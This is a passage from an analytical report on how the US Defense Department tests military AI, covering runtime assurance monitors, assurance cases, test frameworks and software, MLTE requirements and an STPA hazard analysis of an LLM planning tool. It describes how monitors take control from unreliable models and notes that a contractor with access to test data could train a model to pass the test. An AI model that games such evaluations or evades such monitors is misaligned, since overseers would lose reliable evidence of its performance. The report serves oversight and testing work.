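The first remedy is to involve testers early. Before a program starts, they can ask whether enough relevant data exists, whether the vehicle can power and cool the necessary computers, and whether people could realistically do the jobs the plan gives them. They can also catch badly chosen performance targets. For example, if a contractor earns more for detecting every chemical attack, it will train a detector that sounds the alarm too often, and soldiers will stop using it. Developers can't decide how sensitive to make the detector on their own because they don't know how commanders weigh a missed attack against a false alarm.

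The second is to check the training data. Testers verify that the labels are correct, that there is enough data, and that nobody has tampered with it. They then validate that it covers the intended mission and resembles what the system will encounter in the field. Developers should supply a *data card*, which records the data's source, the reason for collecting it and any changes made to it, and a *model card*, which describes the model and its known weaknesses. The guidebook adopts this remedy, which IDA's researchers had disagreed about. It also interprets an existing Pentagon instruction on models and simulations as requiring these checks, so they may bind programs even though the guidebook itself isn't binding. Data cards make the checks easier, but developers write them, and the guidebook does not remove Porter and colleagues' doubt that the Pentagon can do the checks at scale.

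*Formal methods* use mathematics to prove something about software without running every case. Suppose one step in a network calculates 2a − b, where a is always between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Repeating this calculation through every step gives limits on the network's final output that hold for every input in the range.

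Jordan and Sparrow note that proving certain problems cannot occur makes some tests unnecessary. The method is powerful where it applies, but the calculated limits tend to widen at each step, so for a large network they may be too wide to help. Engineers also have to write the property they want to prove as a formula. They can do this for a maximum steering angle, but nobody has a formula for what makes a vehicle an enemy tank.

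The fourth remedy is to buy the necessary information. Jordan and Sparrow advise that if the Pentagon wants a contractor's intellectual property, it has to pay for it and put that in the contract. Recording equipment also takes up space, adds weight and uses power on a vehicle, so a program has to plan for it in the design.

The last remedy concerns the *concept of employment*, the plan for who will use a system, for what and under what conditions. A model that is too unreliable to identify targets alone may still be useful for pointing out places an analyst should check. Since engineers keep changing the model, planners may have to change the concept with it. Changing the concept is a reasonable way to limit risk, but a program can also use it to excuse a bad test result by adding a human supervisor, the kind of late fix the roadmap urged testers to distrust.

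### How runtime assurance works

The Department of Defense describes a design called *runtime assurance* for machine-learning models that perform well on average but fail too badly to run alone. The model normally controls the system, while a monitor checks whether it is safe to rely on the model at that moment. If it is not, a switch hands control to a simpler, more dependable controller.

An uncrewed patrol boat, for example, might travel at 10 meters per second while a neural network steers it using camera images. The monitor is a short program that reads a radar's measurement of the distance to the nearest object ahead. The safe controller can only brake, which slows the boat by 1 meter per second every second.

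The designers first work out when the monitor has to act. From 10 meters per second, the boat needs 10² / (2 × 1) = 50 meters to stop. If the monitor and switch take up to half a second, the boat covers another 5 meters. The radar may be wrong by 5 meters, and the designers want 10 meters to spare. They set the limit at 50 + 5 + 5 + 10 = 70 meters.

1. In open water the network steers, and the monitor only watches.
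2. The boat enters fog. The network mistakes a gray pier for open water and steers toward it.
3. The radar measures 70 meters to the pier, and the monitor signals the switch.
4. Within half a second, the switch disconnects the network and connects the safe controller.
5. The boat stops at least 10 meters from the pier. The switch will not return control to the network until the way ahead has been clear for several seconds, because otherwise control might flip back and forth. Since the boat now faces a pier, an operator has to back it away.

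The design is attractive mainly because nobody has to understand why the network made its mistake. The monitor, switch and brake are conventional software and machinery, so testers can check them with ordinary methods.

It protects only against dangers that the designers foresaw. If another boat approaches head-on at 10 meters per second, it travels 105 meters during the 10.5 seconds that the patrol boat may need to react and stop, so the limit should have been 175 meters. Even with that limit, braking, which was a safe response to a pier, would leave the patrol boat stationary in the other boat's path, where it could still be hit.

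Testers therefore have to check not only the network's own performance but also that the monitor detects danger in time, the switch works in both directions, the safe controller can handle whatever situation it takes over, and the parts don't interfere with each other. If a person acts as the backup, testers also have to check that person's attention, fatigue and reaction time.

A more advanced monitor might also check whether the current image resembles the training data, or whether a tiny change to the image would change the network's answer. In the example, it might have detected the unfamiliar fog before the boat came near the pier. But this kind of monitor usually relies on statistics or machine learning too, so testing it raises some of the same problems as testing the network.

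Runtime assurance is good support for a claim that a weapon stays within set physical limits, but rather poor support for a claim that it chooses the right targets. A simple monitor can keep a drone inside a permitted area, but to check whether a truck is a legitimate target, it would need a second recognizer, which might make the same mistakes as the first. The safe response is also less obvious in targeting, because holding fire protects bystanders but may doom a ship under missile attack.

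### What the September guidebook adds

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers military systems that act physically without continuous human control, whether they use machine learning or complex written rules. It treats runtime assurance partly as protection during tests, because testers can try riskier maneuvers if software can take over before a drone crashes. According to the guidebook, defining the boundary of safe behavior and checking it in real time is a significant challenge.

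Its *cognitive instrumentation* closely resembles the built-in recorder that IDA's roadmap had proposed five years earlier. The system logs what its sensors detected, how it represented its surroundings and how it reached a decision. Engineers can then tell whether a failure came from a broken sensor, a coding error, a poor algorithm or too little training data. In the boat example, a log showing "open water" where the camera had recorded a pier would locate the mistake in perception, though engineers might still not know why the network confused the two. The Department of Defense acknowledges this limit, as well as the cost of building the recorder, the amount of data it produces and a lack of resources for the method.

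An *assurance case* organizes evidence into an argument. The developers state a claim, divide it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. For the boat, the main claim might be that it will not hit anything in the harbor. The smaller claims would be that the radar detects every relevant object, that the switch works within half a second and that the boat stops within 50 meters. Trials could support each of these. The developers also have to list and answer possible *defeaters*, which are facts that would undermine the argument. One defeater here is that other boats move, which no number of successful braking trials would answer.

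This makes an assurance case more useful than test results alone, because a reviewer can see what is missing. But someone has to think of the defeater, and the people who build the case usually want it to succeed. There is also no agreed way to calculate how confident a reader should be in the whole argument. The value of an assurance case therefore depends heavily on independent reviewers who have time to look for gaps.

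*Task-based certification* resembles the roadmap's graded autonomy. The Pentagon could approve the boat for patrols in an empty test area before allowing it into a busy harbor. Certification could usefully keep the roadmap's idea of recording what a fielded system would have done in a task it was not allowed to perform.

Both guidebooks are advisory, and the September one states that it "is not a directive". A program can skip runtime assurance, assurance cases and cognitive instrumentation if it meets the binding requirements another way. Both guidebooks also cover methods that other centers developed further, including a hazard analysis called STPA, and the February one summarizes the test frameworks of the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO).

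The February guidebook describes generative AI and reinforcement learning but leaves fuller treatment to later releases. In June 2025 Jordan and Sparrow said a planned second edition would cover both and add more on formal methods and risk management. They asked for volunteers from test ranges, because the guidebook still needed the view of people who run tests. The September guidebook is also due for regular updates.

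### The offices that have to apply the guidance

The manual was less than six months old when Hegseth's cuts left the office that wrote it with 46 people and no support from IDA. The office's staff must now review AI programs' test plans without help from the institute, which had spent years working out how to test such systems. IDA kept collecting comments on the February guidebook into June 2025 because that work is for a different office.

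DOT&E had 173 systems under oversight at the end of September 2025, nearly four for each of its 46 posts, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). In the fiscal year that ended that month, it approved 87 test plans and published 28 system evaluations. The military services run the tests themselves, so testing continues with a smaller DOT&E, but fewer independent people check whether the tests were good enough.

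The report gives little reason to relax those checks. DOT&E judged the testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 cases. In 10 of the 28 evaluations, it could not reach a full judgment because there was too little data from early fielding and early tests. Of the systems it could judge, 4 of 11 (36%) were effective in operations, compared with 53% over the previous nine years, and 3 of 13 (23%) were suitable for operations, which includes being reliable and safe, compared with 48%. Survivability improved, with 6 of 12 systems (50%) judged survivable, compared with 30%.

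These figures cover all kinds of weapons, and the samples are small. If each system had a 53% chance of being effective, four or fewer successes in 11 would still happen about one time in five. For suitability, three or fewer successes in 13 would happen about one time in 17. The cuts came eight months into the fiscal year, so they cannot explain much of these results.

DOT&E nevertheless supports faster fielding. Its leadership argues that technology and enemy weapons change too quickly for the traditional sequence, in which the contractor, the developmental testers and the operational testers each run their own tests. It wants to combine these tests, use data from the whole life of a system and find faults while they are still cheap to fix. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) supports part of this approach. GAO compared Pentagon policy with the practices of leading companies, which involve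 testers early, test repeatedly, maintain detailed digital models of their products and keep asking users for feedback. It found these practices largely missing from the rules for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending. The Pentagon and the services fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one, that the Navy require a formal process for user feedback.

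Early and repeated testing suits AI particularly well, because the Pentagon learns little from one large test at the end if engineers will retrain the model the following month. Both the reformers and the February guidebook support this approach. But GAO's proposals would give testers more work and require them to start sooner, which is hard to combine with cutting their numbers. DOT&E plans to study which skills the Pentagon has lost through the recent reductions. It already says that testing AI requires more people who understand software integration and data analysis. It also expects to work with FFRDCs over the coming year, though it does not mention restoring IDA's tasks.

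DOT&E lists the lack of operational testing before early fielding among its reasons for finding testing inadequate in 2025. Combining tests also carries a risk, because if contractors and operational testers share events and data to save time, the contractor may learn what is in the independent test set. They can share a test range without sharing that data, but somebody has to keep the test set from the contractor.

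DOT&E says it will overhaul its test policy, guidance and manuals. As of March 2026, according to GAO, the Pentagon planned to revise its department-wide testing policy by the end of the year. The Army and Navy expected to finish their own changes in 2027, and new purchasing policies are due by January 2028. For AI, the most important provision to keep is the one that keeps independent test data away from developers. It takes time and staff, both of which the Pentagon is trying to save, but without it a contractor can train a model to pass the test.

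## Test frameworks and software for the Pentagon's AI office

The manual and guidebooks came from the Pentagon's testing offices. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), whose main job is to get AI into use, published its own testing advice and paid MIT Lincoln Laboratory to write software for running tests. The software works well for image recognizers and similar programs but is poorly suited to the large language models that the Pentagon began buying in 2025. By that year, the office was losing the people who understood testing best.

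### From the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 to spread AI through the military. The JAIC also commissioned CNA's research on Russian military AI. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which would absorb the JAIC, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon to reshuffle leadership roles for AI, data, digital services* (2021). The work had been under the Pentagon's chief information officer, but the new office reported directly to the deputy secretary. Hicks said this change would produce an "empowered" CDAO, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*.

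The CDAO became fully operational on 1 June 2022. *Pentagon’s AI, data office fully operational as leadership posts filled* (Demarest, 2022) lists the leaders the office named that day, including Jane Pinelis, chief of AI assurance, who was therefore responsible for establishing whether the office's AI worked.

In August 2025, the Pentagon had the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* quotes an official's promise that this would add no "review layers or bureaucratic processes". It also reports that senior leaders and technical staff had been leaving since the start of the second Trump administration. Some analysts warned that the Pentagon's AI work could get buried in a larger organization. Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting deputy head, replied in Federal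 News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move let the office work much more quickly.

The CDAO also abolished its technology directorate, which had received more than $340 million for fiscal 2024. MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget* quotes an official who expected "minimal mission impact" because every other directorate had its own technical staff. The official did not explain what would happen to the directorate's employees or projects.

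On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, following a September executive order that requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name does not mean that the Pentagon has what researchers usually call superintelligence, which is a hypothetical system generally more capable than people. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), a version of the Pentagon's announcement, the office's job is to put AI tools in soldiers' hands "at speed and scale". It supports the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations, and the War Data Platform. Existing programs continue under the new name.

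It is no longer clear who assesses AI for the office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website listed only two officials, Mapes and the office's head, Cameron Stanley. Pentagon spokespersons would not describe the office's current structure or confirm who runs Maven, and an anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts were empty. The assessment staff may still be there under another title, but a program manager or member of Congress can no longer find out who checked a model by looking at the website, which used to list the office's leadership.

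### One detector through four kinds of test

On 20 May 2024, when its structure was clearer than it later became, the CDAO announced four frameworks for testing AI (CDAO, 2024). They cover the model, its integration into a system, its human users and its performance in operations. On its website, the CDAO describes three of the frameworks as guides to what to "consider" in a test strategy. They help testers plan but, unlike the later manual, do not set binding rules. The office presents the frameworks as its own work, and the best-documented contribution from a defense research center is Lincoln Laboratory's software.

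CDAO's slide deck *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) defines the purpose of each framework. To see how the frameworks differ, suppose a drone carries a program that finds trucks in video and draws a box around each one for an analyst.

Testers first examine the detection model and its data separately from the drone. They run the model on 1,000 images that the developer has never seen. The images contain 2,000 trucks. The model draws 1,900 boxes, of which 1,800 match a truck. Its recall, the share of trucks it found, is 1,800 / 2,000 = 90%, and its precision, the share of its boxes that were right, is 1,800 / 1,900, or about 95%.

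Testers also have to decide what counts as a match. They usually divide the area where the detector's box and the correct box overlap by the total area the two boxes cover, and often require a result of at least 0.5. If a truck fills 100 by 50 pixels and the detector's box is the right size but 8 pixels off to one side, the result is 4,600 / 5,400 = 0.85, a clear match. From higher up, the same truck may fill only 20 by 10 pixels. The same 8-pixel error then gives 120 / 280 = 0.43, and the truck counts as missed. The 90% therefore means little until testers know how high the drone will fly. In its slides, the CDAO accordingly tells testers to consider the constraints of the system and mission even when they test the model alone.

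**Systems integration.** Next, testers install the detector on the drone and check whether it is reliable, secure and compatible with the other equipment. These tests can reveal problems that remain even when the detector scores perfectly on stored images. For example, the camera may take 30 images a second while the drone's small computer can process only 10, so the detector skips two thirds of them. If the data link and display add a two-second delay, a truck moving at 15 meters per second will be 30 meters from its reported position when the analyst reads it.

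**Human-systems integration.** Testers then measure whether the detector helps people understand a situation and make decisions. Suppose analysts find 1,700 of the 2,000 trucks without the detector and 1,840 with it. Testers should also look at the 200 trucks the detector missed. The analysts found 120 of those when they worked alone but only 60 when they used the detector, because they stopped searching where there was no box. If they had kept searching as carefully as before, they would have found 1,900 trucks in all. Better training or a different display would probably fix this, but testers who compared only the totals would miss the problem.

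Finally, in **operational testing**, an ordinary unit uses the drone on a realistic mission against a realistic enemy, who hides trucks under nets and puts out decoys. Testers check whether the unit finds the convoy in time to stop it. A decoy can matter more here than in the model test, because an analyst who sees a box around it may trust the box and send an aircraft.

The division is useful mainly for locating faults. If the unit misses the convoy, testers who have all four sets of results can tell whether the detector, the data link or the analysts' habits caused the failure. The division also makes it harder for a contractor to pass off a score on stored images as proof that a weapon works.

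But the four kinds of test differ greatly in cost. A model test needs images and a computer, while an operational test needs a drone, a trained unit, a test range and an opposing force. A program that is short of time will be tempted to do the model tests thoroughly and rush the others. The CDAO's software usefully lowers the cost of model tests, which are already the cheapest, but it does little for the tests that programs are most likely to skimp on.

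### What Lincoln Laboratory built

The CDAO paid for this software through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a program that produces tools for testing models and making the tests traceable and repeatable. Lincoln Laboratory's main contribution is MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering), a library for the Python programming language.

Hamilton, Botkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Technologies for Reliable AI Test and Evaluation* that good test tools already existed but did not work together. One group's detector may require images in a different format from another group's dataset, and a third group's scoring program may not accept the detector's output. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE’s Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* notes that a tester can usually connect such tools, but only by writing translation code that takes time and breaks easily.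 With five models, four datasets, three ways of altering the images and two measures of performance, a tester can assemble 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 different tests. If all the components follow a common standard, the tester needs at most 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14 pieces of translation code, one for each component.

MAITE defines that standard for five types of component:

- A *dataset* supplies each image together with its correct answer and a record of facts about it, such as the time of day.
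- A *data loader* hands these out in batches.
- An *augmentation* takes a batch and returns an altered version.
- A *model* takes a batch of images and returns predictions.
- A *metric* compares the predictions with the correct answers.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Overview of MAITE Protocols* (2025) specifies the exact form for each. An object detector, for instance, must return the corners of every box, a label for what is in it and a score for how confident the detector is. Because the protocols don't dictate how the detector produces these outputs, contractors that guard their algorithms can supply a model that testers run without seeing inside. Testers can measure the model's performance, but they still lack the explanation of its decisions that, according to IDA's roadmap, is needed to predict its behavior in new conditions.

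A standard checking program can read the code before anyone runs it and report a component that lacks a required function or returns the wrong type of data. It cannot check what the data mean. Suppose a detection model learned from images that store red before green and blue, but the test images store blue first. Both are valid arrays of numbers, so the code passes the check. The model then receives every image with red and blue swapped and scores worse than it should, and a tester who does not notice may reject a good model. Somebody still has to look at a few images and predictions.

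### A robustness test, step by step

A robustness test measures how much performance drops when conditions get worse. Kitware, a software company, develops a JATIC tool called NRTK that alters images to imitate realistic problems with sensors and surroundings. NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* explains that testers can plug these alterations into MAITE as augmentations. A tester who has to choose between two truck detectors, A and B, could proceed as follows (the scores are again invented):

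1. The tester puts the withheld images into MAITE's dataset format and writes a short wrapper around each detector so that it counts as a MAITE model.
2. The tester picks a metric, such as recall, and runs both detectors on the clean images. A finds 90% of the trucks and B finds 86%.
3. The tester adds an augmentation that simulates haze. A simple version mixes each pixel with the brightness of the haze. If half the light gets through and the haze has a brightness of 200, a truck of brightness 60 becomes (60 + 200) / 2 = 130, and a road of brightness 100 becomes 150. The contrast between them falls from 40 to 20.
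4. The tester runs both detectors on the hazy images with the same metric. A now finds 60% and B finds 78%.
5. The tester repeats this with thinner and thicker haze to find out where each detector becomes useless, and saves the whole procedure to run again on the next version.

System A finds 90% of trucks in clean images and 60% in haze, while system B finds 86% and 78%. If a fraction h of the trucks will appear in haze, A finds 90 − 30h percent of all trucks and B finds 86 − 8h percent. The two are equal when h = 4/22, or about 18%, so the Pentagon should buy B for any region where a larger share of trucks will appear in haze.

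MAITE passes the images, correct answers and records through the augmentation together. If an alteration moves objects in the image, as rotation does, the correct boxes have to move with them, or the metric will count good predictions as wrong. The augmentation can also record the exact angle or amount of haze for each image, so the tester can later see which alterations caused the errors.

Hamilton and colleagues demonstrated their library with the same kind of comparison, using the accuracy of two models on clean and altered images. The demonstration is evidence that the software works, but testers can find out whether a score in simulated haze predicts the score in real haze only by flying in real haze and comparing the two. Some conditions also change the scene itself. In winter, snow covers the trucks and drivers keep to different roads, so a filter that adds snowflakes to summer images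 will probably make the detector look better than it is.

Kitware's other JATIC tool, XAITK, makes salience maps like those in IDA's roadmap. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes plans to combine XAITK with NRTK to explain why models fail on altered images. If haze makes a detector focus on the road instead of the truck, such a map could show engineers where to start investigating the failure.

After the first phase of its work, Kitware received another $2.2 million for one year. The CDAO evidently thought the tools were worth funding further, but an example of a military program that fixed or rejected a detector because of them would be stronger evidence of their value. Kitware's tools are open source, so contractors can run the same tests before they deliver a product, which should catch simple faults early. The Pentagon also has more reason to keep its own test images secret, since contractors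 will know everything else about the test.

### What changed with frontier models

In mid-2025 the CDAO signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which make frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability). In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a central site where its personnel can use generative AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Pentagon plans to add more models to the site. The Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI, however, does not cover generative AI.

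JATIC's *MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering)* describes MAITE as a library for testing supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. For example, the box a model draws on an image either contains a truck or does not. MAITE does not fill the gap because some tasks have no single correct answer for a metric to compare with. If an officer asks a language model to summarize ten intelligence reports, many different summaries would be acceptable, and one omitted sentence may matter more than everything the model got right.

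Testers can work around this in several ways. Experts can grade the summaries, but slowly. Another language model can grade them quickly, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Testers can also replace the task with multiple-choice questions about the reports. MAITE could in principle score these as a classification problem, but a model that picks the right answer from four may still leave it out of a summary.

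The CDAO's other frameworks should carry over to frontier models better than the one for testing models. Testers can compare the decisions of staff officers who have a language model with those of officers who don't, regardless of how the model works. These tests with people and missions probably deserve a larger share of the effort for frontier models, because a benchmark score is less useful to a commander for judging a model's summaries than for judging a truck detector. But they are slower and more expensive, and the Pentagon's leadership is pressing for speed.

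Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented the Pentagon's AI plans at SpaceX in January 2026. According to the War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, he told the CDAO to define measures of "deployment velocity" within 30 days and report on them at least monthly. He named test and evaluation among the barriers the department would now treat as "operational risks". He also set up a team under the research and engineering chief that can waive any requirement not set by law.

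Some of this is defensible, because suppliers replace frontier models every few months and soldiers who wait for a useful tool run risks in the meantime. But these are better reasons to test faster than to test less. A saved test that runs automatically on every new version, as MAITE allows for image recognizers, would remove much of the delay, though the Pentagon would need to pay for an equivalent for language models. If the office reports monthly on how fast it deploys AI but not on how well the AI performs, its managers have little reason to pay for one.

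The power to waive requirements is more worrying. Federal law requires operational testing of major weapons, so the team cannot waive that. But the manual's rules on independent test data are only Pentagon policy, and the team could apparently waive them. The under secretary for research and engineering now oversees this team, the AI office that has to deploy quickly, and the developmental testers who wrote the two guidebooks. He is also the primary sponsor of Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. He could combine fast deployment with good automated testing more easily than several rival offices could. He could also give up the testing when it conflicts with fast deployment, and outsiders would struggle to find out.

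## The Software Engineering Institute's AI engineering practices

Lincoln Laboratory's software makes it easier to test a finished model, while much of the Software Engineering Institute's (SEI's) work on AI is about first deciding which tests matter and building systems that will pass them. The SEI calls this field AI engineering, and since 2020 it has tried to turn it into a discipline with shared methods, as it helped do for software in the 1980s. The methods are sensible and some developers use them, but there is very little public evidence that they improve fielded systems.

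### The three pillars

In October 2020 the SEI announced that it would lead a national AI engineering initiative funded by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. In the announcement, published by AIwire as *Carnegie Mellon’s Software Engineering Institute to Lead National AI Engineering Initiative* (2020), the SEI said that organizations often deployed AI quickly even though it was hard to replicate, verify and validate. In a webcast the following April, the Software Engineering Institute (2021) cited estimates that about 85% of AI projects fail between concept and implementation.

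The SEI published white papers on three "pillars" of AI engineering in mid-2021, according to ExecutiveGov's *Carnegie Mellon’s SEI Unveils White Papers on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering*. It announced an AI Division at about the same time. The institute's director, Paul Nielsen, quoted in Lynch's *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division, Names Director* (2021), compared the division's goal with the SEI's original task in 1984. He wanted to replace "one-time, custom-crafted solutions" with AI programs that others could repeat and rely on.

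The pillars came out of a 2019 workshop on AI for defense. Gaston (2021), in *The Beginnings of AI Engineering*, outlines what each covers. In practice, they change an engineer's work in these ways:

- *Human-centered.* The engineer studies the users and their task before choosing a model, and plans how people will oversee the system and notice when circumstances have changed. The first practice that Dzombak (2021), in *AI Engineering*, recommends is to make sure that AI both can and should solve the problem.
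- *Robust and secure.* The engineer tests the model on damaged, unfamiliar and hostile inputs as well as typical ones. The engineer also checks the model's stated confidence. Of all the objects that a model labels as trucks with 90% confidence, about 90% should be trucks. (The SEI also set up a response team for AI vulnerabilities.)
- *Scalable.* The engineer plans for more than one model on one computer. This means keeping track of many versions of data and models, and making sure that the software runs on the equipment a unit actually has. One of Gaston's slides shows the rapid growth in computing power used for training, and next to it a Black Hornet Nano, a drone small enough to hold in one hand.

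These aims often conflict. A larger model may work better in fog but drain the drone's battery faster. Gaston lists factors to weigh against accuracy, including robustness, computing requirements, size, weight, power and how easily people can interpret the output. The data scientist who trains a model usually can't settle these conflicts alone, because the right balance depends on the mission.

### How MLTE turns a requirement into a test

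*MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) introduced Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE, pronounced "melt"), a process with supporting software for settling these conflicts early. The lead authors worked at the Army's AI Integration Center, and one co-author came from the SEI. MLTE helps people agree on what to test and record whether the model passed, while Lincoln Laboratory's similarly named MAITE makes test components fit together.

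Maffey and colleagues designed it for a common failure, in which data scientists deliver a model that is accurate enough but too slow for the system that needs it. Nobody had told them about the time limit. The process has five steps:

1. The developers and the model's future owners agree on an accuracy goal and how to measure it.
2. The developers train and test the model until it meets that goal.
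3. Both sides meet again to agree on requirements that come from the rest of the system, such as speed, memory and robustness.
4. For each requirement, the developers run a measurement. A short program called a validator compares the result with the agreed limit.
5. The software combines the requirements and results in a report that both sides can read.

There are two meetings because at the start of a project nobody knows how well a model can do the task.

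The hardest part is turning a vague wish such as "the model should be robust" into a test. Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation*, do this with a form that software architects already used. It has six parts, which they illustrate with an imaginary botanical garden that lends visitors cheap devices for identifying flowers. The devices sometimes lose one of the three color channels in a picture. The form then contains:

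- the *stimulus*, a picture with a missing channel;
- its *source*, a loaned device;
- the *environment*, normal operation;
- the *artifact* under test, the model;
- the *response*, which is to identify the flower;
- the *response measure*, which is to identify as many flowers as in complete pictures.

The tester removes the red, green and blue channels in turn from stored test images and compares the model's results with those for the originals. The test is easy to write, but a developer would not know to write it without having spoken to the people who lend out the devices. Other scenarios require 90% accuracy in every section of the garden and limit the model to 30% of the device's processor and 512 megabytes of memory.

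The pass mark for the missing channel has a weakness, because a team could meet it by testing fewer pictures. Brower-Sinning and colleagues use a significance test, apparently passing the model if the test finds no difference between damaged and complete pictures at the usual 5% level. Suppose the model identifies 45 of 50 flowers in complete pictures and 40 of 50 in damaged ones. Its error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but it passes because the p-value is about 0.16. With 500 pictures of each kind and the same error rates, it would clearly fail. It would be better for both sides to agree on the largest acceptable drop in accuracy, say 5 percentage points, and to require enough pictures to rule out a bigger one.

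The SEI has since written a checklist for the second meeting. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) took 163 desirable qualities from three international standards and two earlier studies, merged the duplicates, and removed those that nobody can test on the model by itself, leaving 30 in seven categories. For example, they removed coexistence, a program's ability to share a computer with others without harming them, because a model's developer cannot test it alone. But the system's owner can turn it into a memory limit, which the developer can test. They also dropped "trustworthiness" because it combines other qualities and testers cannot measure it directly.

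### A hazard analysis of a planning assistant

MLTE can only check requirements that someone has thought of, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding more. Safety engineers developed it for complex systems in which unsafe interactions can cause accidents even when no part has failed, as the *STPA Handbook* explains. Thomas (2020) divides the method into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how they could happen. The analyst then writes constraints to prevent the unsafe actions.

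*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) applies STPA to a language model that answers staff officers' questions about military planning orders. A single order can exceed 100 pages, so the tool could save a lot of time. Schulker identifies the loss, the hazard, 17 unsafe actions and several types of constraint. An invented case about a bridge can fill in the rest of the analysis.

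The loss is a commander making a planning decision based on faulty information. The hazard, the dangerous state that can lead to that loss, is the tool returning a wrong answer.

The analyst draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. In this example, a clerk loads orders into the tool and an officer types a question. An embedding model converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A retrieval program finds passages in the orders with similar numbers, and the language model writes an answer from those passages. The officer reads the answer and advises the commander. The clerk learns about a mistake only if an officer notices and reports it.

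**Unsafe control actions.** For each action in the drawing, the analyst asks how it could cause the hazard:

- It does not happen when it should. The retrieval program fails to supply a relevant passage that exists.
- It happens when it shouldn't. The program supplies an irrelevant passage.
- It happens at the wrong time. The program supplies the passage after the officer needed it.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long. The language model's answer ends before it reaches an important exception.

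Schulker's list includes the first three examples but nothing of the fourth kind. It does cover the role of people, since one entry is that nobody oversees the tool's answers.

**Causal scenarios.** An order allows a battalion to use the north bridge until 0600. A later amendment reads only "paragraph 3b: change 0600 to 0400". The clerk loads both documents correctly. When an officer asks how long the battalion can use the bridge, the retrieval program finds the original paragraph but misses the amendment, which does not mention a bridge. The language model answers "until 0600" and cites the paragraph. The officer checks the cited paragraph, which does give 0600, and the battalion arrives at 0500 to find the bridge closed.

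No software failed. The language model's summary accurately reflected the text it received, so it would have earned a perfect score on a benchmark for faithful summarization. The officer also provided the kind of oversight that programs tend to offer as a safeguard.

The constraints Schulker suggests are controls on the data, automated tests and rules on how often to retrain. For the bridge, the clerk should have to merge each amendment into the full order before the tool may use it, and testers should ask the tool about amended paragraphs after every update. The test can become an MLTE requirement, such as giving the current answer to 99% of these questions. By the calculation used for IDA's roadmap, the tool would have to answer 299 independent questions without an error to support that figure with 95% confidence.

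Schulker also compared the 17 unsafe actions with published measures of language models. Some classes of measures were unrelated to the losses that the tool's designers had to prevent. As of January 2024, Schulker found no useful measures in the literature for unsafe actions involving cyber and information security, such as giving an answer to someone without permission to see it. A testing program that ran only the popular benchmarks would have spent effort on irrelevant scores and missed some of the main risks.

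STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so a program with a limited budget can't use it to decide which one to fix first. It also depends on the analysts' imagination and takes a lot of work. Crombie (2025), for example, identified 13 control structures in one organization's language-processing tool. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) found that STPA's main concepts and steps needed only a few adaptations for AI. This is evidence that analysts can use STPA on AI, but not that the resulting systems have fewer accidents.

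### CaTE and the measurement of trust

In the bridge example, the officer trusted the tool more than it deserved. In 2023 the SEI and the Pentagon's research and engineering office launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to study this problem. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* explains that there were no established standards for measuring calibrated trust. CaTE planned to develop these standards, as well as methods for gathering evidence that a system deserves trust. It also planned case studies involving people in live and simulated settings.

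It is difficult to measure whether soldiers trust an AI system the right amount, because a soldier can accept recommendations at a rate that matches the system's accuracy without telling right ones from wrong ones. Suppose an AI sight recommends 100 targets to each of two soldiers, 80 of the recommendations are right, and each soldier accepts 80. One accepts 64 right recommendations and 16 wrong ones, no better than accepting them at random. The other accepts 76 right ones and only 4 wrong ones. To tell the two soldiers apart, testers have to know which recommendations were right and record which ones each soldier accepted. A questionnaire about attitudes, such as IDA's, cannot do this by itself.

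An Army laboratory that studies soldiers' behavior took on CaTE's work on weapons. Its researchers gathered data from more than 80 soldiers in tabletop exercises, simulations, mock battles and engineering events, according to *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*. They also created a survey about trust in AI weapons. The soldiers are a much more relevant group than the online workers who sorted cartridges for IDA. But the article is an overview of methods, written while the researchers were still collecting and analyzing data. It does not establish how well the soldiers' trust matched the weapons' performance, or whether the survey predicts what soldiers do.

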